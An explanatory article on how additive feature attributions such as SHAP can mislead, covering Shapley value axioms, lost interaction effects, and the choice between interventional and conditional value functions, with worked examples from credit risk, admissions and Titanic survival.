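# How additive feature attributions such as SHAP can mislead

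## What is an additive feature attribution, and what does it promise?

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes in facts about a case (the features) and returns a number (the prediction). For example, a bank's model may take an applicant's debts and years in the job and return a risk of default. If the rule is short, anyone can read it and see why it gave a particular prediction. Nobody can do this with a thousand decision trees added together or a large neural network, so analysts use post hoc explanations, which a separate program computes after the model is trained.

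An additive feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each feature a score. The scores sum to the prediction minus a baseline, usually the model's average output. Suppose a bank's model gives applicants 23 risk points on average and gives one applicant 39. The attribution divides the 16-point difference among her features, perhaps 10 points for her debts and 6 for her short time in the job. The best-known approach is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods and a software library. SHAP scores features by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group has earned together among its members.

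People act on lists like these. The applicant may pay off a loan before she applies again. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) computed SHAP scores for models of mortality in 14,407 people, kidney failure in 3,939 patients and the length of hospital procedures. They argue that in medicine the patterns a model has learned often matter more than how well it predicts. An auditor who suspects discrimination may look up the score for sex or ethnicity and clear the model if that score is near zero. All of these readers treat the score as a fact about a model whose inner workings they never see. Their trust is justified only if the score is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the property of the model they take it to describe.

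The general form comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They treat the explanation as a small model in its own right, g, which stands in for the large model f on a single case x. The inputs of g are switches, one for each of the M features, with zᵢ = 1 if feature i is present and zᵢ = 0 if it is missing:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

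The explanation g equals the baseline φ₀ when every switch is off, and φ₀ + Σφᵢ, which should equal f(x), when every switch is on. Any effect a feature has in combination with others must fit into its single number φᵢ. Six existing methods share this form, including some developed without game theory in mind. The form alone does little to determine the φᵢ, though, because 16 points can be split into two parts in infinitely many ways.

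### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, and according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, it has since become a central concept in the theory of cooperative games. Such a game consists of n players and a function v that gives the worth of every group S of them, with v = 0 for the empty group. What player i adds on joining a group, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), is her marginal contribution. It usually depends on who is there already: if the early members have borne the costs of setting up, a latecomer looks more productive than she is. Shapley's way round this is to let the players join one at a time in every possible order, credit each with what she adds on joining, and take the average:

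φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all groups S that do not include player i, and the fraction is the share of the n! orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before player i.

Lundberg and Lee give a toy example that can be worked by hand. A sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if she has both, and 0 if she has neither. For a patient with both, the task is to divide the 2 points between the two symptoms, which can be added in only two orders.

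| Order of joining | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Cough, then fever | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Each symptom gets 1, and the two scores sum to 2 as they should. When Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people online to divide the credit in this game, the answers were much closer to the Shapley value than to the output of rival methods. But those people could see the whole game, while a reader who sees only "fever 1, cough 1" could not guess that either symptom alone would have produced a 5.

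The case for the Shapley value rests on four properties:

- Efficiency: the players' values sum to the worth of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them get the same value.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: in the sum of two games, each player gets the sum of her values in the two.

Together these four properties single out the Shapley value. If any one is dropped, other rules satisfy the remaining three. Without symmetry, one could give each player what they add when the players join in one fixed order. Without the dummy property, one could split the total equally among all players. Without additivity, one could split it equally among the players who are not dummies. Without efficiency, one could double every Shapley value. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) uses the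 same four properties. Some texts list three but impose the same requirements. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* build efficiency into the definition of a value, and Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* words the efficiency condition so that it also covers dummies.

The uniqueness proof in *The Shapley value* shows what each property does. It starts with a game in which a group earns 1 if it includes every member of some team T, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are dummies and get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts, and efficiency makes each amount 1/|T|. Every game is a weighted sum of these team games, so by additivity each player's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in the team games. The sickness score, for instance, is 5 times the game of fever alone, plus 5 times the game of cough alone, minus 8 times the game of the two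 together, so fever gets 5 − 8/2 = 1, as before. The proof relies most on additivity, which the notes call harder to motivate than the other properties. Additivity is natural if the two games are, for example, two services whose costs the players share, but less so if playing both games at once changes how people behave.

### From players to features

To use any of this on a model, one needs players and a worth for every group of them. Lundberg and Lee take the features of a single case as the players. A group S is then a set of features whose values are known, and its worth is the prediction one would expect on knowing those values and no others, measured from the average prediction:

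v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] − E[f(X)]

Before any features of a case are known, the expected prediction is the average one, φ₀ = E[f(X)]. The expectation changes as features are revealed one by one, and it equals f(x) once all of them are known. A feature's SHAP score is the change in the expectation when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features. The value function, v, gives the expectation when only some features are known. There is more than one way to define it, because a model built to take twenty numbers has no obvious output for twelve.

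Treating predictors as players is an older idea than SHAP. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, trace it to Kruskal in 1987 and to Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001, who divided up the variance that a regression explains. Lundberg and Lee added a claim about the whole class of additive methods. According to their theorem, only the Shapley value has all three properties they ask for: local accuracy (the scores and the baseline sum to the prediction), missingness (a feature absent from the case gets zero) and consistency (if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall).

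The theorem holds once symmetry is added as an assumption. It draws on a 1985 result of Young's that also uses symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee wrongly regard as redundant in their setting. A method that credits the features in one fixed order, the same for every model, satisfies all three properties without symmetry. In the sickness example, it would give fever 5 and cough −3, which sum to 2, and a symptom's credit would never fall if its contribution rose.

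Even so, the result only covers how to divide a game's payout once the game has been chosen. The axioms don't determine which game to use, or show that a fair share of the payout is what someone wants when she asks why the bank turned her down. Kumar and colleagues' main complaint is that the problem the Shapley value solves is a poor match for the ways people use the solution.

### How the scores are computed

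Summing over all groups of features takes a number of steps that doubles with every feature added, so working methods take short cuts.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which predates SHAP. LIME switches off random subsets of the features, runs the model on each variant, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the original case. In the paper's example, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The fitted coefficients have the additive form, but they need not sum exactly to the prediction minus the baseline, because the fit is approximate.

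KernelSHAP keeps LIME's regression but changes the weights. Lundberg and Lee found the one weighting that makes the coefficients Shapley values. It gives the most weight to variants with nearly all or nearly none of the features switched on, and it forces the sum to be exact. The method works on any model, but with many features it can only sample the variants, so its scores are estimates.

TreeSHAP computes SHAP values for decision trees and sums of trees, the usual choice for tabular data. Lundberg and colleagues used the structure of the trees to reduce the exact computation from exponential to polynomial time, with no sampling noise. An earlier shortcut credited features only in the order in which each tree tests them, so it gave too little credit to features near the root.

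Neural networks have slopes, and integrated gradients make use of them. The method, which Sundararajan and colleagues set out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ (a black image, for example) to the actual input x, adds up the slope of the output with respect to each feature along the way, and multiplies the result by the distance that the feature has moved:

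φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). They also have several uniqueness theorems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each theorem fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, and this caution applies to SHAP as well.

### Where the scores do what people expect

There is one case in which a SHAP score is just what a newcomer would take it to be. Let the model be linear,

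f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_M x_M,

and let the features be statistically independent, so that knowing some of them tells one nothing about the rest. When only the features in S are known, each of the others enters the expected prediction at its average:

E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ (for j in S) + Σ βⱼE[Xⱼ] (for j outside S)

Now let feature i join. Its term changes from βᵢE[Xᵢ] to βᵢxᵢ and no other term moves. The marginal contribution is therefore βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), whichever features are known already. An average of identical numbers is that number, so

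φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]).

The bank's model can serve as a check. Let risk be 20 + 0.5 × (debt as a percentage of income) − 2 × (years in the job), and let the averages be 30 per cent and 6 years. The average prediction is 20 + 15 − 12 = 23. An applicant with debts of 50 per cent and 3 years in the job gets 20 + 25 − 6 = 39. Her score for debt is 0.5 × (50 − 30) = 10 and her score for employment is −2 × (3 − 6) = 6, which together make up the 16 points. (Lundberg and Lee print the intercept, here 20, as the baseline in their version of this formula. That must be a slip, because the total would then be 36.)

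For a linear model, the formula gives SHAP scores several properties that people tend to assume they have in general. A feature that the model ignores has β = 0 and always scores zero. The sign of a score shows whether this applicant's value pushes the prediction up or down compared with the average value. Bringing her debts to the average, with her job unchanged, would lower her predicted risk by exactly 10 points. Dividing the score by the distance of her debts from the average gives the coefficient, 10/20 = 0.5, and with it the effect of any other change in her debts. Integrated gradients give the same scores if the baseline is the average applicant, because the slope of a linear model is the same all along the path. Even in a linear model, though, an applicant whose debts are exactly average scores zero for debt, however much weight the model puts on it.

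The derivation needs both assumptions. If people with little time in the job also tend to carry more debt, learning one changes the expected value of the other, and part of the debt term ends up in the score for employment (unless the value function ignores such relations). If the model is not linear, the marginal contribution varies from group to group, and the score averages different numbers, as fever's score of 1 averages 5 and −3.

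Analysts also combine scores to rank features for a model as a whole. They usually compute the scores for every record in a dataset, then average the absolute values for each feature. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative scores from canceling, which in the linear case would make every feature's average over the population exactly zero. The average absolute score in that case is |βᵢ| times the feature's average distance from its mean, so a feature can rank high because the model gives it a large coefficient or because people differ a lot in it. The same model can therefore yield a different ranking in another town, where people may differ more in some features and less in others.

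Averaging also hides effects that are large but rare. A feature that adds 5 points for one person in a hundred and nothing for the rest has a mean of 0.05, below a feature that adds 0.1 for everyone. Lundberg and colleagues say one advantage of having a score for every individual is that they could identify uncommon risk factors with large effects on the risk of death.

### Three ways to be misled

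When a model is not linear, a score can mislead for three different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

An attribution score may be a bad estimate. Sampling methods give somewhat different scores on each run, and Lundberg and colleagues point out that users have to check whether the scores have converged. This can be slow. For the kidney data, they estimated that a general-purpose sampling method would need almost two days of processor time for ordinary scores and more than three years for scores for pairs of features. The remedy, where feasible, is more computation or an exact algorithm such as TreeSHAP.

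A score can also be correct but mislead a reader who takes it to measure something else. Fever's score of 1 is exactly its average contribution over the orders of joining, so more computation would not improve it. But a doctor who reads it as the benefit of bringing the fever down is badly wrong, because without the fever the sickness score would rise from 2 to 5. The remedy is to find out what the score measures, and sometimes to compute a different number.

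Finally, someone with an interest in the outcome may have manipulated the score. A bank that wants to pass an audit often builds the model, prepares the data and decides what counts as a feature. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a sensitive feature and a second, harmless-looking one that always matches it. Under the value function that Lundberg and Lee define, the sensitive feature's score depends on whether the analyst includes the matching feature as a separate player, so two fairness audits of the same model can produce different scores. A bank with something to hide could exploit this deliberately, though an honest analyst could also run into it by accident.

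## What do the scores lose when features interact?

In the sickness example, a fever adds 5 points if the patient doesn't have a cough and subtracts 3 if the patient does. Here the features interact, meaning the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. An additive attribution gives fever a single number, so it cannot show both the 5 and the −3, and it has no entry for the two symptoms together.

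Kumar and colleagues take this to the extreme with a model that is nothing but an interaction:

f(x) = x₁ · x₂ · x₃

The features are independent and each has a mean of zero. For the case x = (10, 1, 0.1), the prediction is 10 × 1 × 0.1 = 1. To get the scores, one first needs the worth of every group S of known features. With independent features, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values, so the known features enter at their actual values and the unknown ones at their means:

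v(S) = ∏ xⱼ (for j in S) × ∏ E[Xⱼ] (for j outside S)

The baseline is zero, so there is nothing to subtract. If any feature is unknown, the second product contains a zero and v(S) = 0. Learning that x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 1, for example, doesn't change the expected prediction. Only the full set has a nonzero value, which is 1. So in every order of adding the features, the first two add 0 and the last adds 1. Each feature comes last in two of the six orders, so each scores 2/6 × 1 = 1/3. With d features, each would score f(x)/d.

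The features x₁ = 10, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0.1 each receive a score of 1/3, although changing them affects the prediction very differently. Raising x₃ by 0.1 doubles the prediction to 2, while raising x₁ by 0.1 increases it only to 1.01. Every feature also gets 1/3 in the cases (1, 1, 1) and (−10, −1, 0.1).

The equal split is partly justified. Moving any one of the three features back to its average takes the prediction from 1 to 0, so in that respect they matter equally. But a reader who sees only three scores of 1/3 can't tell that the prediction would fall to 0. A model that adds three separate contributions of 1/3 would produce the same scores, yet the same change would lower its prediction only to 2/3.

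### Different models with the same scores

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares two simple models at the point (1, 1, 1), again with independent features that average zero. The worths of the feature groups differ between the models, as the table shows.

| Known features | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | x₁ + 2x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 |
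| x₁, x₂ | 2 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃ | 2 | 1 |
| x₂, x₃ | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 3 |

Every feature scores 1 in both models, yet raising x₂ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the first prediction and 2 to the second.

Any rule that gives each feature a single score loses some information of this kind, so the problem is not specific to the Shapley value. A game with three features has seven worths, one for each non-empty group of features, but only three scores. With 20 features, there are 1,048,575 worths and 20 scores.

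Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, spell out where the interactions go. They break the prediction into components, one for each group of features, where a group's component is whatever it contributes beyond the components of all the smaller groups inside it. (These are the weights of the team games in the uniqueness proof.) The SHAP score of feature i is then

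φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

where fᵢ is the component of the feature alone, fᵢⱼ that of a pair and fᵢⱼₖ that of a trio. The formula divides each interaction equally among its members. The product model has a single nonzero component, f₁₂₃ = 1, and each feature gets a third of it.

A feature's components can also cancel, leaving it with a score of zero. Kumar and Scheidegger's group describe an admissions model, f(g, d) = g + d − 2gd, in which g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments. The model admits an applicant if f is above zero, which happens only when g and d have opposite signs. It rejects a woman who applies to department 1, because f is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, but admits a man who applies there, because f is 2. If both features average zero and are independent, her components are 1 for gender, 1 for department and −2 for the pair. The pair's component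 is split equally, so each feature scores 1 − 2/2 = 0. An auditor would see a score of zero for her gender, even though the model would have admitted her if she were a man.

### The dispute over the additivity axiom

Critics of SHAP have looked for the fault in its axioms, and additivity is the obvious candidate. Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 game theory textbook, which Kumar and colleagues quote, calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms. The complaint is that the sum of two games doesn't have a very clear meaning.

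But dropping the additivity axiom makes matters worse, because it permits an equal split among all players who are not dummies. Kumar and colleagues consider this split in a linear model with independent features, where every feature that is not exactly at its average would get the same score, whatever its coefficient. In the bank's case, the applicant would get 8 points for her debts and 8 for her short time in the job, instead of the Shapley values of 10 and 6. Kumar and colleagues therefore accept that a method of this kind seems to need additivity to yield anything meaningful about an additive model.

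They object that the axiom brings no such benefit elsewhere. For the product model, the Shapley value and the crude equal split are identical. For a reader who wants to know which changes in the data would move the prediction most, SHAP scores are as uninformative for the product model as the equal split is for a linear model.

Additivity is useful in practice when the model is itself a sum. TreeSHAP, for example, can score each tree separately and add the results because the axiom holds. But dropping the axiom would not let the scores record interactions, because the output would still be one number per feature, and recording an interaction takes a different kind of output.

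### How common is the problem?

*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2019) examines a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96 per cent chance of survival. The paper explains this prediction by revealing his features in two different orders. In both, his sex comes first and lowers the prediction by 19 percentage points. If his class comes next, it lowers the prediction by another 6.6 points, and his age then adds 81.2. If his age comes before his class, age adds only 26.6 points and class adds 48. Age and class together add 74.6 points either way, but the order determines how much is attributed to each, and even whether second class raises or lowers the prediction. SHAP averages the attributions over such orders. LIME and SHAP give different signs to all three features.

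To find out how often this happens, they took 28 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, fitted four models to each, and explained 50 cases per model, which makes 5,600 explanations. Their method, iBreakDown, measures what a pair of features contributes beyond the two separate effects:

E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − E[f | xᵢ] − E[f | xⱼ] + E[f]

It reports the pair as an interaction if this quantity is larger in size than either separate effect and neither feature is already in a stronger reported pair. According to the paper's text, about 71 per cent of explanations contain an interaction, but the counts in its tables give 2,036 of 5,600, or 36 per cent.

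| Model | Explanations with an interaction, out of 1,400 |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 205 (15%) |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 466 (33%) |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 650 (46%) |
| Random forest | 715 (51%) |

The first row is odd, because trees of depth 1 test one feature each, so their sum is an additive model. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these cases to correlations in the data. Another possible cause is that boosted trees for yes-or-no outcomes usually add up log-odds, and converting log-odds to probabilities introduces interactions.

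Even the lower figure can include interactions between features that hardly matter, because the method sets no minimum size, and it leaves out a large interaction if either feature has a still larger effect alone. It also doesn't measure how often interactions mislead readers. The benchmark does show that the frequency of interactions varies greatly with the data. On one dataset, all 150 explanations of the three non-additive models contained an interaction, and on another none did.

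*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) examines how interactions affect global explanations, which draw one curve per feature for the model as a whole. An additive explanation can leave an interaction out, credit it in full to every feature involved, split it equally as SHAP does, or include only the part that a best-fitting additive model can capture. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network on 50,000 simulated records from a formula whose interactions they knew, then compared several of these methods. The methods produced curves with broadly similar shapes but allocated the interactions somewhat differently. The researchers consider all the allocations valid and see no way to measure which is better. One interaction, x₁x₂, was not visible in any of the curves because it averages to zero over features spread evenly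 between −1 and 1.

The explanations can also be used as models to predict the real outcomes. On data about bicycle rentals, the neural network had an error of 0.38 and the best additive explanation had an error of 0.98. Including pairs of features in the explanation reduced its error to 0.60. On a credit dataset and a pneumonia dataset, pairs made practically no difference. SHAP scores averaged into curves had an error of 1.02 on the bicycle data. Adding up the individual scores for each case gave an error of only 0.37, because those scores must sum to the model's prediction for that case. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the individual scores describe the model well.

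### Explanations that include interactions

SHAP scores can accurately describe generalized additive models, a large class of models that are sums of curves, one per feature, each of any shape. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the scores reproduce these curves exactly (each measured from its average) if the values of missing features are drawn from background data without regard to the known ones. This holds even if the features are correlated. Bordt and von Luxburg also fitted such a model to real data and ran KernelSHAP with its default settings, and the scores fell almost exactly on the model's curve. The problem here therefore comes from interactions, since a curved effect does no harm by itself.

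For other models, they propose n-Shapley values, which score every group of up to n features. With n = 1 these are ordinary SHAP scores. With n = 2 they are the interaction scores that Lundberg and colleagues had already introduced for pairs. The score of a pair is its joint surplus,

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S),

averaged over the groups S that contain neither feature. The scores of the single features then shrink or grow so that the total still equals the prediction. For x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), x₁ gets 1, the pair of x₂ and x₃ gets 2, and everything else gets 0, which is a perfect description.

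The product model needs n = 3, where the three-way interaction appears as a single score of 1. With n = 2, that interaction is divided among smaller terms, so each of the three pairs scores 1/2 and each single feature scores −1/6. The total is correct (3/2 − 1/2 = 1), but the model has no effects of single features or pairs. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that scores up to order n recover the model's components if no interaction involves more than n features, which covers both cases. The same holds for the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices, two other ways to score interactions. An analyst who stops at pairs is therefore assuming that larger interactions are absent or negligible.

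Shapley residuals are a more modest remedy that leaves the scores unchanged and attaches a warning to each. Kumar and colleagues picture the groups of features as the corners of a cube, with an edge wherever one feature joins a group, and label each edge with the joining feature's marginal contribution. For feature i, they keep the labels on its edges and set all the others to zero. They then find the game whose edge labels are closest to these by least squares. The worth of the full group in that game is i's SHAP score, and the remaining mismatch on the edges is i's residual. The residual is zero exactly when the feature contributes the same amount to every group.

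In the admissions model, gender contributes +1 when the department is unknown and −1 when it is known. The best fit is off by one half on each of the four edges, so gender has a score of 0 and a residual of length 1. Residuals can also be computed for groups of features. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, x₂ and x₃ each have a nonzero residual, but the pair has a residual of zero, which means they interact only with each other. A single feature's residual can show that its score leaves something out, but not what. Computing residuals exactly also requires the worth of every group, and with 20 features the cube has more than ten million edges.

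### What interactions cost to compute and to read

The number of interaction scores grows quickly as larger groups of features are included. A model with 20 features has 20 ordinary scores, 210 with pairs included, 1,350 with trios, and over a million with groups of every size. Bordt and von Luxburg evaluate all the groups, which limits them to small datasets. The scores are also hard to estimate, they note, because each group's value is an average over sampled records. With up to a million samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, and they could detect a seven-way interaction reliably but not measure it precisely. With too few samples, the estimates included effects of smaller groups that were not in the model.

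In a language model, the features may be the words or passages of a prompt, and a thousand of them form 499,500 pairs. *SPEX* (2025) handles more than 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It masks parts of the input in patterns taken from the theory of error-correcting codes, which lets it find the few large interactions in far fewer runs than a full search. The paper warns that the method can fail if the interactions are not sparse. Butler (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reports that SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs, which can be prohibitive for a large model. ProxySPEX needs fewer because it fits boosted trees to the masked outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. The features it selects influence the output over 20 per cent more than those chosen by methods that score features singly. It relies on the observation that large interactions in language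 models tend to come with smaller ones among the same features. The product model shows that this need not hold, since its three-way interaction has no smaller ones inside it.

Interactions also make other exact explanations hard to compute. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) studies the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction however the others vary. For a neural network that is a sum of one-feature networks, the number of checks needed to find this set grows in proportion to the number of features. If the network allows interactions, even among a small fixed number of features at a time, the worst case requires exponentially many checks. The problem becomes manageable again if the interactions are sparse and overlap little, which is much the same condition that SPEX relies on.

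Explanations that include interactions can also be harder for people to use. *SPEX* acknowledges that going through the interactions by hand can be slow. Tan and colleagues tested 50 people with some training in machine learning, each of whom saw one type of explanation of the bicycle model. Among those with five additive curves, 75 per cent identified the two most important features in the right order, against 58 per cent of those with a decision tree of similar accuracy, which can represent interactions. A third of the curve group found an error in the data that was visible in both types of explanation, against 8 per cent of the tree group. The curve group took 12 minutes on average, and the tree group 17.5. The curves described a whole model, so the result does not carry over directly to a list of SHAP scores for one case. People with curves also did worse on one task when the explanations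 used only two features. All seven people with a small tree could work out how a rise in temperature would change the prediction, but only one of the seven with additive curves could.

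## What does it mean to leave a feature out?

A trained model cannot run with one of its inputs missing. The bank's formula, 20 + 0.5 × (debt) − 2 × (years in the job), gives no result if the years are blank. To leave a feature out, an analyst has to replace its value with another, and the value function determines which. Two value functions are common.

The interventional value function fills in the missing features from background data, which is a sample of records, and ignores how they relate to the known ones. Write x_S for the applicant's known values and X_R for the rest of the features in a randomly drawn record:

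v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)] − E[f(X)]

To leave features out, a program keeps the applicant's values for the other features, replaces the omitted ones with values from one background record after another, runs the model on each combined record and averages the outputs.

The definition of v(S) that Lundberg and Lee gave is the conditional value function, which fills in the missing features with values that are likely given the known ones:

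v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] − E[f(X)]

This amounts to averaging the model's predictions over people who share the applicant's known values. (Papers also call interventional scores "marginal" or "off-manifold", and conditional scores "observational" or "on-manifold".)

The two agree when the features are independent, so the earlier examples did not have to choose. Now suppose that people with little time in the job tend to carry more debt. Applicants with 3 years in the job have average debts of 40 per cent of income instead of 30, and applicants with debts of 50 per cent have spent 4 years in the job on average instead of 6. For the applicant with debts of 50 per cent and 3 years in the job, the expected predictions are:

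| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 23 |
| Debts | 33 | 37 |
| Years in the job | 29 | 34 |
| Both | 39 | 39 |

The interventional scores are still 10 for debts and 6 for the job. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that for a linear model these scores are always βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), however strongly the features are correlated. Under the conditional function, debts add 14 if they come first and 5 if they come second, so their score is the average, 9.5, and the job's is 6.5. Half a point has moved from debts to the job because her short time in it already suggests that her debts are high.

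### What the tools compute

Computing the conditional value function requires the distribution of the missing features given every possible group of known ones, which analysts seldom have. KernelSHAP avoids this requirement by assuming that the features are independent. As *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) explains, the program takes the missing values from training records regardless of the known values. When features are dependent, this produces interventional scores, even though KernelSHAP is defined using the conditional value function.

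| Tool | Defined with | Computes |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Conditional | Interventional |
| TreeSHAP, original version | Conditional | Disputed |
| TreeSHAP, interventional version | Interventional | Interventional |
| shapr, the package of Aas and colleagues | Conditional | Conditional |

The original TreeSHAP uses the number of training records that reach each leaf of a tree, and Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional. But Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (*Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, 2020) tested it on a dataset small enough to compute the conditional scores directly, and found that its output roughly followed the interventional scores.

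### Two models that agree on every real record

The difference can be much larger than half a point. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two coin flips, x₁ and x₂, that always match. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model is f = x₁, and the case to explain is (1, 1). The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the attributions for x₁ and x₂ must add up to 0.5.

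| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two functions differ only in the row for x₂. The interventional function replaces x₁ with a fresh flip even though x₂ is 1, so learning x₂ changes nothing and the scores are (0.5, 0). Under the conditional function, x₂ = 1 guarantees x₁ = 1. Whichever flip comes first therefore adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each flip 0.25.

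A second model, f = x₂, gives the same output as the original on the only real records, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its conditional scores are again (0.25, 0.25), but its interventional scores are (0, 0.5).

Frye and de Mijolla's group argue more generally that if the features always satisfy some equation, one can work that equation into the model without changing any prediction on real data. Here the equation is x₂ − x₁ = 0. The model f = x₁ + 10(x₂ − x₁) also agrees with the twins on every real record, and its interventional scores are −4.5 and 5. A reader of those scores would conclude that two strong effects nearly cancel, though no real record shows such effects.

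The interventional scores correctly show which input the formula uses in each of the three models. But all three treat real people identically, so for someone who cares only about that treatment, any difference between their explanations reflects only an incidental choice in how the formula was written.

### Inputs that never occur

The interventional scores separate the twins only because the calculation runs them on (1, 0) and (0, 1). These inputs are off-distribution, meaning that real data rarely or never contain such combinations of values. Kumar and colleagues give a more typical example, in which an analyst has added a third feature that is the product of the first two, x₃ = x₁ · x₂. To find the worth of x₁ and x₂ together for the record (1, 2, 2), the program keeps the 1 and the 2 and takes x₃ from some other record, say −0.5. The model then predicts for (1, 2, −0.5), where x₃ is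 no longer the product. The training data contained no such record, so training did nothing to make the model's output there sensible, but that output still enters the scores.

Frye and de Mijolla's group measured how often the scores were wrong on artificial data with a known correct explanation. Each record had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1 per cent of records, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, and an outlier detector learned to find these records with 100 per cent accuracy. A correct explanation should give those five features the five highest scores. The interventional scores failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional scores had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

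This happens because pasting readings near 0 into a record whose readings are near 1 creates an outlier, which the detector flags. But the test suits the conditional function, because outliers here are records that break a correlation, and the researchers could draw missing values from the exact distribution, which nobody has for real data. The errors also depend on how a given model extrapolates. A linear model extrapolates in a straight line, so its interventional scores stay simple, while a neural network may extrapolate in almost any way. A model's owner can also exploit this freedom in how the model extrapolates.

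### Credit for features the model never uses

Conditional scores avoid impossible records, but in the coin example they give x₂ a score of 0.25 even though f = x₁ ignores it. Janzing and colleagues explain that this does not violate the dummy property, under which a player who adds nothing gets nothing. The property applies to the game v, and x₂ does add something to the conditional game, because knowing its value changes the expected prediction. The Shapley axioms still hold for v, but they no longer guarantee a score of zero for a feature that f ignores.

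Conditional scores can credit features that a model does not use, even with ordinary data. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the other seven also received conditional credit. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, it received conditional credit and the other features' share fell, although body mass index was not an input to the model.

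This is useful in some audits. A lender may delete ethnicity from its data but keep a postcode that reveals it, and a conditional score for ethnicity can expose that proxy, although Chen and colleagues note that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can too. But Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor may see credit for a protected feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

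Conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues consider two features, A and B, and then add C, an exact copy of B. With two features, A comes first in half of the orders and after B in the other half, so its score is the average of its contribution alone and its contribution after B. With three features, A comes first in only a third of the orders. In the rest, B or C comes before it, and since either gives the same information, A's contribution alone now has a weight of 1/3 and its contribution after B has a weight of 2/3.

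In the bank's case, A is the applicant's debts, B is her years in the job, and C is the same period in months. Her debts add 14 alone and 5 once the time in the job is known:

- Without the copy: debts 14/2 + 5/2 = 9.5, years 6.5.
- With the copy: debts 14/3 + 2 × 5/3 = 8, years 4, months 4.

Debts used to score 3 points more than the job, but now the two job features together score the same as debts, even though neither the model nor its predictions have changed. Aas and colleagues suggest adding up the scores of dependent features and reporting the total for the group, but here that gives the job 8 instead of the original 6.5. Treating years and months as one feature when calculating the scores would restore the 6.5. Interventional scores do not change if the model ignores the copy, although a retrained model might split its weight between the two columns.

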